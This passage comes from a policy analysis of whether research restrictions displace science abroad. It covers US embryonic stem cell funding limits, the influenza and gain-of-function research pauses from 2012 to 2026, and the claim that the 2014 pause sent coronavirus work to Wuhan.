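The decline in 2001 came too early for Bush's August announcement to explain much of it. Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so most papers published in 2001 came from work begun before the announcement. They attribute the early decline to uncertainty after the 2000 election and accept that uncertainty may also explain some of the later shortfall.

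They got a similar result when they used ordinary papers from the same journals as the comparison instead of research on RNA interference. But when they used research on adult and animal stem cells, the American shortfall was significant only in 2002–03. They distrust this comparison because scientists who gave up on human embryos could easily switch to adult or animal cells, which would lower both sets of figures. If many switched, the limit pushed some Americans towards a less contested method, much as the containment rules favoured Genentech's artificial insulin gene.

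In a later study, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (2015), Vakili, McGahan and colleagues conclude that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They identified 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010. Americans contributed to 34% of them, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference and slightly above their share of other stem cell research.

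The two results are largely compatible. Vakili and colleagues counted only 42 papers in the field's first five years, so even a severe shortfall in that period would hardly affect the total of 1,847 papers. Both teams describe an early lag followed by a recovery. The limit seems to have delayed American research by a few years rather than permanently reducing it.

### Whether foreign research grew because of the limit

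These figures compare the United States with the rest of the world, so they can't show by themselves that any work moved. Suppose American and foreign scientists would each have published 100 papers without the limit. Furman and colleagues' average shortfall of 41% for 2002–07 would result if Americans published 59 papers and foreigners still published 100, with no leakage. The same shortfall would result if Americans published 74 and foreigners 126 because foreign laboratories had taken up every lost paper, which is 100% leakage.

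A 100% leakage rate would require foreign research to have grown by about a quarter more than it otherwise would have. Furman and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the growth of embryonic stem cell research and that of RNA interference research. They describe this as a worldwide result, but their equation has a separate term for American papers, so it seems to reflect mainly foreign ones. The result counts against a high leakage rate, although a study that started from only 16 stem cell papers might not detect a moderate foreign increase. They also warn that their data can't isolate the funding limit's effect on any particular foreign country.

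The cell lines that scientists used also suggest that the funding limit did not drive most of this research out of the United States. Owen-Smith and McCormick found that only 19 of the 132 papers they examined used or derived lines that NIH would not fund. Much of the work in those 19 papers took place abroad or in teams of American and foreign scientists. But most foreign scientists apparently used lines that Americans could have studied with federal grants.

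Foreign laboratories also had an early start. Well before Bush's announcement, BioCentury's *Pluripotent, but not quite global* reported that researchers at Monash University in Melbourne and their colleagues had derived two stem cell lines from embryos donated in Singapore. It also warned that American universities might fall behind foreign and private competitors. Thomson had long worked with an Israeli scientist, and by 2001 Israel, Australia and Britain all had leading groups.

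Israel and Singapore later did very well in stem cell research. Levine found that Israel's share of stem cell papers was 6.5 times its share of papers in the general comparison group, and for Singapore the ratio was 8.8. He notes that the countries with the best results had long had supportive policies, and that most of them also funded the research. Furman and colleagues add that few countries changed their rules much in response to Bush's policy. The countries that gained most would therefore probably have done well without the US limit on federal funding.

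Countries with stricter rules than the United States lost the most. Vakili and colleagues classified the other countries as flexible (including Britain, Israel and China) or constrained (including Germany, France and Japan). They credited each joint paper to every country involved.

| Share of papers | Human embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
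|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

Over the whole period, the flexible countries' unusually large share of this field matches a shortfall in Germany, Japan and similar countries, not in the United States. Work may have moved out of the constrained countries, or those countries may only have done less while others did what they would have done anyway. Because shares must add up to 100%, either explanation would fit this pattern.

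Foreign research also kept growing as the American limit ended. *The Race Is On* (DeRouen, McCormick and colleagues, 2012) found that American publication slowed between 2008 and 2010 and fell in the last year, while foreign publication kept increasing. If the limit had been the main cause of foreign growth, lifting it in 2009 should have reversed the trend. This evidence is fairly weak because papers lag behind policy and the new American rules soon met political and legal challenges.

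Vakili and colleagues cite interviews from Dominique McMahon's doctoral thesis on China, India and Brazil. Several people in each country told her that regenerative medicine was a strategic field to enter, partly because the United States and others were reluctant to pursue embryonic stem cell research. These interviews provide some direct evidence of motive, which most claims of displacement lack, but they don't show how much research was displaced. China also did unusually well in RNA interference, according to Levine, so much of its rise in stem cell research probably reflected the general growth of Chinese science.

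The case for displacement is strongest for deriving new stem cell lines, the work that destroys embryos. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields* (Moon and Cho, 2014) separated this work from research on how the cells develop and how medicine might use them. It found that the United States did well in the field overall but almost lost its standing in derivation. Citing the same study, Vakili and colleagues report that in 2002–05 the share of derivation research held by countries with flexible policies was 17.8% higher than their share of the field as a whole.

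Derivation accounted for less than a tenth of the field's papers, so even a large shift in derivation barely affects the totals. But derivation was the work that opponents of embryo research most wanted to prevent. As with human insulin, the leakage rate may have been much higher for the restricted experiments than for the field as a whole.

### Donors, states and foreign partners

The American recovery began in 2004, too soon for state money to have caused it. California's voters approved a state stem cell fund that year (Proposition 71), but lawsuits were still holding up the fund in early 2006. Furman and colleagues report that New Jersey became the first state to pay out research money, in December 2005.

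Private donors moved faster but favoured famous universities. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, while the federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005. Furman and colleagues used public pledges and company support to estimate that private funding roughly matched public funding in the years after 2001.

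The top 25 American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, but other American institutions had still not fully recovered by 2007. Furman and colleagues' interviews suggest this is because the funding limit did the most harm where scientists had little besides federal money. Much of the research that switched to private money therefore probably stayed in the United States but moved to richer universities.

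State money mattered later. Vakili and colleagues put state funding for the field at $250 million in 2007, nearly three times the $88 million that NIH reported for fiscal 2008. The figures may not be comparable, because Furman and colleagues say that by 2007 states had granted researchers only a limited part of the money they had approved. From about 2007, publications rose quickly in the five states that had started funding early, including California and Massachusetts, and fell in states that never funded the field. California produced 30% of American papers in the field. It was already strong in biology, but the timing suggests that its fund made a difference.

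*Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argued that the federal limit had increased total funding worldwide by prompting states, companies and donors to contribute. That is plausible for California, whose voters would have had less reason to create a fund if NIH had been funding the work freely. But the extra money seems mostly to have made up for missing federal money, since the American share of papers in the field ended up no higher than the American share of papers on RNA interference.

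American researchers also got around the limit by working with foreign partners. Almost 30% of American papers in the field had co-authors abroad. According to Vakili and colleagues, Americans worked with partners in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields. Furman and colleagues found that papers with only American authors fell most, while joint papers dropped in 2001 and then recovered.

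In a joint project, the foreign laboratory could do the work that the American laboratory could not pay for with federal money. This is a mild form of relocation, in which the experiment moves abroad but the American scientist stays at home. Its extent is hard to measure because international collaboration was also growing in other fields. But Americans' strong preference for partners in countries with flexible rules suggests that the US funding limit, or at least the rules abroad, influenced their choice.

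### What publication counts miss

Levine points out that some of the American shortfall may reflect work that moved into private companies, where scientists have less reason to publish. A rule that restricts only public money should encourage this kind of displacement, which publication counts are worst at detecting. If much work did move to companies, the studies overstate the American loss and understate the displacement within the country.

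The paper counts also don't show whether researchers moved abroad. Levine cites a 2006 newspaper report that Singapore was attracting leading stem cell researchers with money and freedom. When such a researcher moves, the American count falls and the Singaporean count rises, but the same would happen if an American gave up stem cell research and an unconnected scientist in Singapore started.

Simple counts also give every paper the same weight. Owen-Smith and McCormick wrote their article just after two of the field's most celebrated papers, by Woo Suk Hwang's team in South Korea, were retracted because of fraud. A simple count made before the fraud came to light would have treated such papers as South Korean progress. In The Scientist's *Policies stymie stem cell progress*, the policy researcher Brian Salter raised a broader objection to Levine's study: publications measure only the science.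 They don't show who holds the patents or who is close to a treatment.

Paper counts are a particularly poor measure of embryo destruction, which is what the policy's supporters cared about. A laboratory can publish many papers on one old stem cell line without destroying another embryo, and a private clinic can destroy embryos without publishing anything. None of these studies estimates how many embryos the limit saved in the United States or how many additional embryos laboratories elsewhere destroyed because of it. Calculating a leakage rate for this policy would require both estimates.

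## The influenza research pause of 2012 and the US funding pauses of 2014 and 2025

The pauses on influenza research were meant to address the danger that a virus altered in a laboratory might escape and start a pandemic, whereas the US limits on embryo research rested on moral objections. The bird-flu virus H5N1 has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from one person to another. In 2011 two teams reported that they had made forms of it that could spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin and also ran a laboratory at the University of Tokyo.

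### A halt that bound the main rivals

The 60-day halt of January 2012 began with a letter in Science and Nature, *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012). Its 39 signatories agreed to stop work likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, but they could still study viruses found in nature. They included Kawaoka and Hualan Chen, who led a rival group at the Harbin Veterinary Research Institute in China. Most of the others worked in the United States, and the rest worked in Europe, Canada, Japan, mainland China and Hong Kong.

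The 2012 pause was meant to give experts from other countries time to discuss how the work could proceed safely, according to Grady's *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* (2012). (Grady names the recombinant DNA moratorium as the only earlier suspension of biomedical research in the United States, overlooking the 1974 moratorium on fetal research.) Fouchier later said fear of misuse had not been a driving concern. Live Science's *Controversial Bird Flu Research to Resume* reported that both journals eventually published the two teams' papers without removing details.

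Fouchier, Kawaoka and Chen had all signed the 2012 pause statement, so the groups best able to take over one another's experiments had promised not to. This made the work much less likely to move to another laboratory than under a rule in a single country. A laboratory outside the group could still have started such work, but it would have needed scarce high-containment rooms for animals, and its researchers would have had to justify the work to colleagues and journals afterwards.

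The halt lasted a year instead of 60 days. In October 2012 three of its leading signatories, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), argued for lifting it in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, then waited another three months for it to end. Unlike the scientists in 1974, who had a date to wait for, the influenza researchers had no new end date once the 60 days passed. No breach seems to have come to light, although, as with recombinant DNA, outsiders could hardly have detected one.

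### Why laboratories restarted at different times

In January 2013 the signatories declared the halt over. They wrote that its aims had been met "in some countries" and were close to being met in others, according to *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends*, a report by CIDRAP, the infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. But *Transmission Studies Resume For Avian Flu*, the letter by Fouchier, Garcia-Sastre and colleagues, asked scientists to wait in any country that had not yet decided on conditions for the research. The medical news site MDedge pointed out that this kept the research in the United States on hold for the time being.

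Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium* reported that scientists in the Netherlands, Canada, China and elsewhere could resume the research. Laboratories in the United States, and those abroad that depended on US money, had to wait. The US health department published its criteria for funding the research about a month later.

Not all the countries that decided earlier chose weaker safeguards. Fouchier and colleagues reported that advisers to the Dutch government still considered an enhanced form of biosafety level 3 appropriate for the Rotterdam laboratory. Canada's public health agency required level 4, the strictest level, for H5N1 viruses that could spread efficiently between people, so an American who moved such a project to Canada in early 2013 would have had to work at that level.

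For a few weeks, the research was allowed in some countries but still paused in the United States. A month was far too short to move a project abroad, however, and Americans expected a decision soon, so they had little reason to try. Dutch or Chinese teams that started experiments that month were mostly catching up after stopping their own research for a year, rather than doing extra work. The uneven restart may have shortened American laboratories' lead by a few weeks, but because foreign teams resumed their own work rather than because American projects moved abroad.

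### Hualan Chen's study of May 2013

On 2 May 2013 Science published two related H5N1 studies by Chinese teams. One, by Chen's group, described laboratory-made hybrids of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic flu virus, some of which spread between mammals. Anyone going by publication dates could easily conclude that China had continued such work while Americans paused.

The publication date is misleading. Chen's group said it had finished all the experiments before the moratorium, according to *Study*, a CIDRAP news report on the paper. The group did the work at Harbin under enhanced biosafety level 3 conditions, nominally the same as those in Rotterdam.

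That is the group's own account, and Chen had good reason to give it, since she had signed both letters. But the group can't have done the work after the halt ended, because only about fourteen weeks passed between then and publication. That is hardly enough time for peer review, let alone for a large set of animal experiments as well. So the work took place either before the halt or in breach of it, and there is no sign of a breach. If the group's account is right, the study fails the test of timing and doesn't count as displacement. The group's laboratory records could confirm this.

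A graph of papers by year would nevertheless put these experiments in the first year after the halt.

### The funding pause of October 2014

On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal money for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. SARS and MERS are coronaviruses that cause severe pneumonia. Agencies could still fund tests on natural viruses, unless the tests were likely to have either effect. The government wanted time to study the risks and benefits of the experiments. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals.

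The pause worked through US government funding, so it covered American grants in Rotterdam as well as in Wisconsin, but not research paid for in other ways. The White House asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily, but it could not compel them to and had no way to know whether they did.

A decade later, federal policy still generally did not cover privately funded research, apart from the rules on who may possess, use and transfer certain dangerous agents (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). A company permitted to hold such a virus therefore faced fewer limits on how it used the virus than a university with an NIH grant.

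When the pause ended, NIH director Francis Collins said it had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had since let ten of them continue. Agency heads could make exceptions for research they judged urgently necessary for public health or national security. The other eleven projects remained stopped, some for about three years.

With so few projects, a couple of moves would change the leakage rate greatly. If the pause had caused two extra projects abroad, the rate would have been 2 ÷ 11, or about 18%. The pause would still have reduced the total hazard unless the foreign projects were more than five and a half times as hazardous as the ones that stopped. Enhanced level 3 laboratories in Rotterdam or Harbin don't look that much more hazardous on paper, but a single badly run laboratory could be enough to cancel the reduction.

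### What Kawaoka and Fouchier did next

Kawaoka and Fouchier were unusually well placed to relocate their work. Kawaoka already had a laboratory in Tokyo, and Fouchier worked in a country whose advisers had approved his safeguards. Either could have used money from outside the United States without breaking the American rule. Both continued to publish influenza research during the pause, but this does not establish whether they relocated stopped projects, because the pause did not cover most influenza research. The public record does not seem to show that either man transferred a stopped project to another funder or laboratory.

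The two groups' later behaviour suggests that they mostly waited. By early 2019 the US health department had approved funding for both under the new review, and Kawaoka's approval covered the same H5N1 grant that the pause had stopped in 2014. If the groups had already completed the experiments with Japanese or European money, they would have had less reason to go through a federal review to do them. The pause therefore most likely delayed the work by more than four years, although some of it may have continued elsewhere.

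Permit and grant records may contain better evidence. Erasmus needed a Dutch permit for its work with modified viruses, so an application to start new experiments there between 2014 and 2017 could show whether the Rotterdam group had found other money for them. Japanese grant records could do the same for the Tokyo group. Less famous groups are even harder to trace, because a junior researcher who switched to another virus or left the field would not appear in either set of records.

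### The missing count

No one seems to have published a count of these experiments by country before, during and after the pause. Researchers could compare thousands of papers on stem cells, but this field consists of a few dozen studies by a handful of groups, and experts disagree about which studies belong in it. A strict count would have too few papers in any year to show a trend, and a count of every paper on how flu viruses change would consist mostly of work that was not paused.

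The US government has more of the information needed to measure displacement than it releases. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the health department tells other federal bodies how many projects involve certain higher-risk pathogens but does not report the number more widely. Even a complete US count would not show how much of this work is done in other countries.

Neither of the official reviews done during the pause seems to estimate how much work the pause had sent abroad, and in 2016 it would have been too early to tell. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, wrote the government's long study of risks and benefits, which the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity drew on for its recommendations in May 2016. The board wanted the government to look for ways to oversee all the most worrying gain-of-function research in the United States or by American companies, whoever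 paid for it, and to discuss oversight with other countries. It clearly recognised that a rule based on federal money left others free to do the work.

### The executive order of May 2025

President Trump directly addressed foreign and private research in an executive order of 5 May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The Biden administration had prepared a broader policy that was due to take effect that month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. Trump told officials to revise or replace that policy.

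He told agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern", such as China, and in any other country without adequate oversight. They also had to stop funding other biological research in those countries that might threaten public health or security. Everywhere else, including in the United States, they were to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at least until a new policy was ready.

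The foreign provisions are based on a claim that American money had spread risky research to places with weak safeguards. The best-known example is the money that reached the Wuhan Institute of Virology through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York charity. If the claim is right, cutting the money reduces hazardous work abroad as well as at home, and leakage could be negative. This is plausible for a laboratory that can't replace its American grant, but much less so for a well-funded state institute like the one in Harbin. An agency that stops funding a foreign laboratory also loses the right to inspect it and set conditions, much as NIH lost its influence over IVF clinics.

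The order also covered work that restricted institutions moved abroad. Recipients of federal grants for biological research would have to certify that they did not run, join or fund dangerous foreign research that broke the new rules. An American university could therefore no longer use its own funds to pay for a laboratory abroad, as Lilly did in 1978, without risking its grants. Penalties included the immediate loss of federal funding and up to five years without new grants. These penalties applied only to recipients of federal money, so they would not affect a scientist who resigned and took a job in Singapore, or a company that never wanted a grant.

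Trump asked for a strategy within 180 days "to govern, limit, and track" research done without federal money, along with a proposal for any new laws the strategy required.

### The projects stopped in 2025

On 18 June 2025, NIH notified researchers in its *Implementation Update* (2025) that it was ending support for the foreign projects Trump had singled out and suspending all other projects that met his definition. The notice also covered collaborations in which NIH provided help but no money. NIH refused to consider exceptions, although nearly half the projects in the 2014 pause had eventually received them.

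The 2025 order also defined the research it covered far more broadly than the 2014 pause, which was limited to three types of virus. It applied to research on any infectious agent or toxin if the research might have serious consequences for society and sought or achieved any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ resistant to a useful drug.

By July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research, according to the campaigning organisation Treatment Action Group (2025). The group also cited a letter, obtained by Science, in which NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. The total that NIH finally stopped is unclear. GAO confirms that NIH suspended funding in June, but its description of the suspension gives no number.

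Treatment Action Group argues that most of the tuberculosis studies used common techniques to find out how the bacterium resists drugs or evades the immune system, and that some aimed to weaken it. Citing the Washington Post, it adds that Memoli overruled NIH experts to include nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies they considered safe. In a post reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said that officials at its infectious disease institute had been told only to list projects that might fit the definition, but had shortened the list on their own judgement. Memoli then made them submit the full list, according to the post. The two sides seem to be describing the same event, but they disagree about who should decide which projects are dangerous.

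This affects the leakage formula because, if many of the suspended studies posed little danger, the pause removed less hazard than the number of projects suggests. Scientists who took such studies abroad would add little hazard there either, so the loss to the United States would be mainly scientific. A broad definition gives more researchers a reason to leave without making the public proportionately safer.

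### The policy of July 2026

Trump had asked for the new policy within 120 days, by early September 2025, but it is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the pause with a ban on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, at home or abroad. Agencies may fund research that could have one of the seven outcomes only after an independent panel has confirmed that it is not covered by the ban.

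The remaining projects also stay suspended until agencies have issued guidance and set up the panel. The government gave itself 90 days to set up the panel, but the policy gives two different deadlines for the guidance, 120 days and 180 days. Under the 180-day deadline, projects that NIH stopped in June 2025 would wait until January 2027. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November 2026 as the policy's expected start.

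Private research remains largely unrestricted. Universities and companies that receive federal money for biology must report once a year any dangerous or potentially dangerous work that others fund. Those without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, and warned that they might otherwise find it harder to get grants or contracts later. The government acknowledges in a footnote that it needs a new law to stop all such work by American organisations, and it leaves private funding to a working group. Trump's original deadline for a strategy on private research was 1 November 2025.

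The annual reports would show for the first time whether projects at federally funded institutions switched to private money after the ban. But the government will treat the reports as business secrets where appropriate, so outsiders may never see the figures. And a company with no federal grants, the most obvious place for displaced work to go, does not have to report anything.

Researchers can also keep federal support for purely computational work if no country or institution of concern takes part. This exemption could encourage a less hazardous substitute, as happened with Genentech's artificial insulin gene. The policy still covers laboratory work based on a computer's design if that work meets the definition.

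### Warnings and defences

Scientific organisations have warned mostly about lost knowledge, not about laboratories moving. In a letter on behalf of 40 organisations, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) told NIH that the suspensions would hamper the development of treatments and leave the country more vulnerable to infectious disease. Think Global Health's *Gain of Fiction* argues that the order's terms are broad enough to stop a high school biology class. ASM's Allen Segal was more conciliatory about the 2026 policy. He told CIDRAP that it was a step towards making other countries meet American standards, but that the United States should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk banning useful research.

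The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, welcomed the policy because it prohibits them. His *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) also praises the policy's flexible treatment of borderline cases. NIH presents the foreign restrictions as a way to strengthen safeguards around the world in its *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. They do so for research that needs American money, but for other research the government can only encourage other countries to stop, as the policy does.

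In *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*, Redfield and Moffit (2026) defend the order but warn that a later president could quickly reverse it. They want Congress to create a permanent board with the final say over federal grants for risky research. Robert Redfield ran the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during Trump's first term. He and Moffit believe that Covid-19 probably came from a laboratory in China, which remains contested.

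A permanent board might increase displacement, though, because researchers could no longer wait out the limits, as Kawaoka seems to have done after 2014. But a law could also cover private research in the United States, which an order about federal grants can't.

### Departures since 2025

As of autumn 2026, there seems to be no documented case of a person or project that moved abroad, or to a private funder, because of the order on gain-of-function research. American scientists are leaving for other reasons. Associated Press' *Meet the researchers leaving the US because of Trump's funding cuts* (October 2026) reported that foreign universities were recruiting them with offers of stable funding and academic freedom. It attributed the departures to cuts across science and political interference, which affect many people who have never worked with viruses.

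Jason McLellan, a virologist at the University of Texas whose earlier research was fundamental to the Covid vaccines, told Zimmer and Mandavilli (2025) in March 2025 that he was starting to look into moving abroad. The pause did not prompt this, since he spoke more than a month before Trump's order. His reason was that the government had cancelled pandemic research, including an antiviral programme he worked on. His laboratory designs vaccines, so if he left, the country would lose valuable research but probably very little of the hazardous work that Trump wanted to stop.

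Some of the paused research might also have ended without the order, and any that would have should be left out of the denominator of the leakage rate. The New York Times article *Lab Leak Fight Casts Chill Over Virology Research* had already reported that funding was drying up for American scientists who collect or alter dangerous pathogens, as the argument over Covid's origins made such work controversial.

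The studies of stem cell funding suggest a way to separate these causes. Researchers could track the scientists whose awards NIH suspended in 2025 alongside similar biologists who faced the general cuts but not the suspension. If the first group left the country or moved to private employers significantly more often, the order would be the likely reason. Researchers would still need to find out what those scientists worked on in their new jobs, because a count of departures would not distinguish a tuberculosis researcher who moves to London from a flu researcher who resumes a banned experiment there.

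## The claim that the 2014 pause sent coronavirus research to Wuhan

The most widely repeated claim that a research pause displaced work is about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the Chinese city where doctors found the first cases of Covid-19. During the funding pause that began in October 2014, the US government was paying the institute to study bat coronaviruses related to SARS. People have drawn three conclusions from this, and often use evidence for one to support another.

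### Relocation, substitution or a gap in the rule

Some people believe that US officials moved the research to China to get around the pause, which would be relocation. *Why US Outsourced Bat Virus Research to Wuhan* (Lin, 2020), a paper for a Berlin policy consultancy, suggested this early in the pandemic. According to its abstract, Anthony Fauci, then head of NIH's infectious disease institute, approved a $3.7 million project in 2015, after the Obama White House had banned "monster-germ" research. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2023) also mentions the pause first and then a grant from the same year. The opening statement at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing described the laboratory work as "outsourced" to Wuhan by EcoHealth Alliance, the New York charity that held the grant, rather than by US officials. A charity can hire a subcontractor for many reasons, so that word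 alone doesn't imply that anyone was avoiding a rule.

Another possibility is that Chinese laboratories took up work that American ones dropped, which would be substitution. Hardly anyone seems to claim this outright. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the risky bat-virus engineering that links America to Wuhan* comes closest. It describes how the pause halted the work of Ralph Baric, a coronavirus expert at the University of North Carolina, and how the Wuhan institute later outdid him with similar techniques. It also reports Senator Rand Paul's accusation that Fauci made a huge mistake by trading American know-how to China. But know-how can spread without a pause, and usually does.

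Critics of NIH more often argue that the pause failed to stop work that the United States was already funding in Wuhan. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know makes this case in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, based on emails it obtained by suing NIH. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University chemist and long-standing opponent of such experiments, makes the same argument. If they are right, the pause didn't displace this work, because it was already under way in Wuhan.

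### The order of events

The best record of the dates is *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor*, a 2023 audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General. The auditors, who work for the US health department but independently of NIH, read the grant files and the letters between NIH and EcoHealth.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Baric asks Zhengli Shi, who leads the Wuhan coronavirus team, for genetic data on a bat virus, and she sends it | MIT Technology Review |
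| 27 May 2014 | NIH awards EcoHealth a grant to study the risk from bat coronaviruses | HHS Office of Inspector General |
| 1 June 2014 | The Wuhan institute's part of the grant begins | HHS Office of Inspector General |
| 17 October 2014 | The White House announces the pause | HHS Office of Inspector General |
| 2015 | Baric publishes a study of a hybrid coronavirus after NIH lets him continue | MIT Technology Review |
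| September 2015 | The Wuhan team makes two hybrids of bat coronaviruses | U.S. Right to Know |
| 28 May 2016 | NIH tells EcoHealth that the pause may cover its research | HHS Office of Inspector General |
| 7 July 2016 | NIH decides that the pause does not cover it | HHS Office of Inspector General |
| 2016 and 2017 | EcoHealth and the Wuhan team publish two papers on engineered bat coronaviruses, the second of them on hybrids | MIT Technology Review |
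| 19 December 2017 | The pause ends | HHS Office of Inspector General |
| 31 May 2019 | The Wuhan institute's part of the grant ends | HHS Office of Inspector General |

### Whether officials moved the work to China

NIH awarded the grant almost five months before the pause, so officials can't have created it in response. Lin's date of 2015 is wrong and may come from NIH's release of the second year's money in June 2015. Lin's article of the same title also repeats a newspaper's claim that the Wuhan institute received the whole $3.7 million. The auditors found that the institute received $598,611 over five years, about a fifth of what NIH awarded EcoHealth for that period.

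The collaboration began before the grant. *Coronavirus Research in China* (Clarke and Lam, 2021) describes the 2003 SARS outbreak as a catalyst for cooperation between Chinese and Western virologists. Shi's team had spent years sampling bats in southern China as part of an EcoHealth-led surveillance programme.

EcoHealth also had a reason to choose China apart from the pause, since the bats it planned to study lived there. The summary of the NIH-approved project, quoted by Good Morning America, proposed to study bats and wildlife markets in "an emerging disease hotspot (China)". But laboratory work on the viruses could have been done in America, as Baric's was, so the fieldwork explains only part of the arrangement.

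Moving the work abroad would also have been a poor way to escape the pause, because the restriction applied to US government money wherever researchers spent it. In a letter of 28 May 2016, NIH warned EcoHealth that it would not release new funds for any research in Wuhan that the pause covered. An official trying to protect a project would have done better to find it a private or foreign funder.

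Distance may have made the pause easier to evade, though. NIH has no direct relationship with a grant holder's subcontractors and relies on the grant holder to supervise them. EcoHealth staff met people from the institute at least 20 times between June 2014 and December 2019, but NIH knew only what EcoHealth reported, usually once a year.

The emails from 2016 contain some evidence against the claim that senior officials deliberately sent the work to China to avoid the pause. A committee of NIH scientists was reviewing whether the pause covered the project. One member, a deputy director of the division responsible for such research, raised no objection. The next day she asked a colleague, "Is any of our money going to China". Her question suggests that she did not know of any such plan.

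The size of the grant doesn't suggest a transfer either. NIH's award to EcoHealth fell every year, from $666,442 in 2014 to $581,646 in 2018. But the Wuhan institute's share may have grown. The officer in charge of the grant told the deputy director that the institute would get about $160,000 in each of the last three years. That would leave only about $119,000 for the first two years combined, unless the institute ended up with less than planned. An increase might follow a schedule in the original application, or it could mean that EcoHealth moved laboratory work to Wuhan after October 2014. EcoHealth's annual budgets would show which explanation is right.

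The grant began before the pause, so the pause cannot have caused it, but it could have influenced later experiments. In May 2016 EcoHealth reported the two hybrids from the previous September and proposed further experiments, including some with hybrids related to MERS. The timing fits, but there is no evidence that the pause prompted these additions. No known document connects them to it, and the team had a scientific reason for them, since it wanted to know which bat viruses threatened people.

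### Whether the Wuhan team took over American work

Substitution is more plausible than relocation in one respect. Baric's and Shi's groups shared data and laboratory mice early on but later became more like competitors, according to MIT Technology Review. Both wanted to identify dangerous coronaviruses first and to prepare vaccines against them. A rule that stopped one group would give the other a better chance of doing so first.

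But the pause did not stop Baric for long. He argued that his work was urgent and unlike the influenza experiments that had prompted the pause, and NIH eventually let him continue. His study appeared in 2015, so he probably lost less than a year, and little more than a year at most. MIT Technology Review reports that NIH granted every request for an exception. If that is right, the researchers on the eleven projects that NIH did not allow to continue never asked for one.

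The Wuhan team made its hybrids eleven months after the pause began. This would meet the test of timing if the team had not already planned them, but it probably had. MIT Technology Review describes the 2014 grant as supporting research with the same kind of techniques that Baric had pioneered. A laboratory with its own large collection of bat viruses had good reason to adopt those techniques once it could. This was therefore most likely continuation by others, with the Wuhan team learning from Baric's group as it would have done without the pause.

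The pause might still have encouraged the Wuhan team to work faster or take on experiments it would otherwise have left to Baric, but nothing in the public record shows this. A letter from Baric handing over an experiment would be good evidence, and so would a grant application in which Chinese researchers described the American pause as an opportunity. Interviews in the stem cell field recorded that kind of motive, but nobody seems to have published similar interviews with Chinese coronavirus researchers.

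### How NIH reviewed the project in 2016

There is much better evidence that the pause had a gap. NIH first learned of the two hybrids from EcoHealth's progress report in May 2016, about eight months after the Wuhan team had made them. A funding pause depends on researchers telling the funder what they are doing, and NIH found out too late to stop the work. Steve Massey, a bioinformatics professor at the University of Puerto Rico, told U.S. Right to Know that NIH should have examined such experiments closely before anyone made the viruses.

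NIH asked for an explanation, and EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, replied on 8 June. He wrote that the researchers had believed the pause did not apply because the hybrids consisted of SARS-like bat viruses, not SARS. He added that the main virus had never been shown to infect people or make them ill, and that he thought the proposed MERS-like hybrids were very unlikely to cause disease. He said the team would stop and tell NIH at once if any hybrid grew much better than expected.

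The committee mostly accepted this. Its members answered by email, several with a single sentence. The chief of NIH's respiratory diseases branch wrote that the SARS-like viruses were "technically not covered by the pause". She saw more potential for gain of function in the MERS experiments but thought Daszak's promise to stop was enough.

On 7 July NIH told EcoHealth that the project could proceed if EcoHealth agreed to stop work on, and report, any virus that grew more than ten times as well as the original. NIH also barred EcoHealth from spending the next award on research that the pause covered. Daszak replied that he was happy to hear "our Gain of Function spending pause has been lifted", which suggests he had considered the project paused while NIH was deciding.

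The deputy director was still worried after the letter went out, and asked whether NIH needed to approve the Wuhan laboratory for work at biosafety level 3. The grant officer replied that the institute was a major virology centre and worked with the World Health Organization. Colleagues then discussed whether a separate US rule on especially dangerous agents applied. They decided that it probably did not, but didn't ask the agency that ran it. The published emails do not show anyone checking the laboratory's safeguards.

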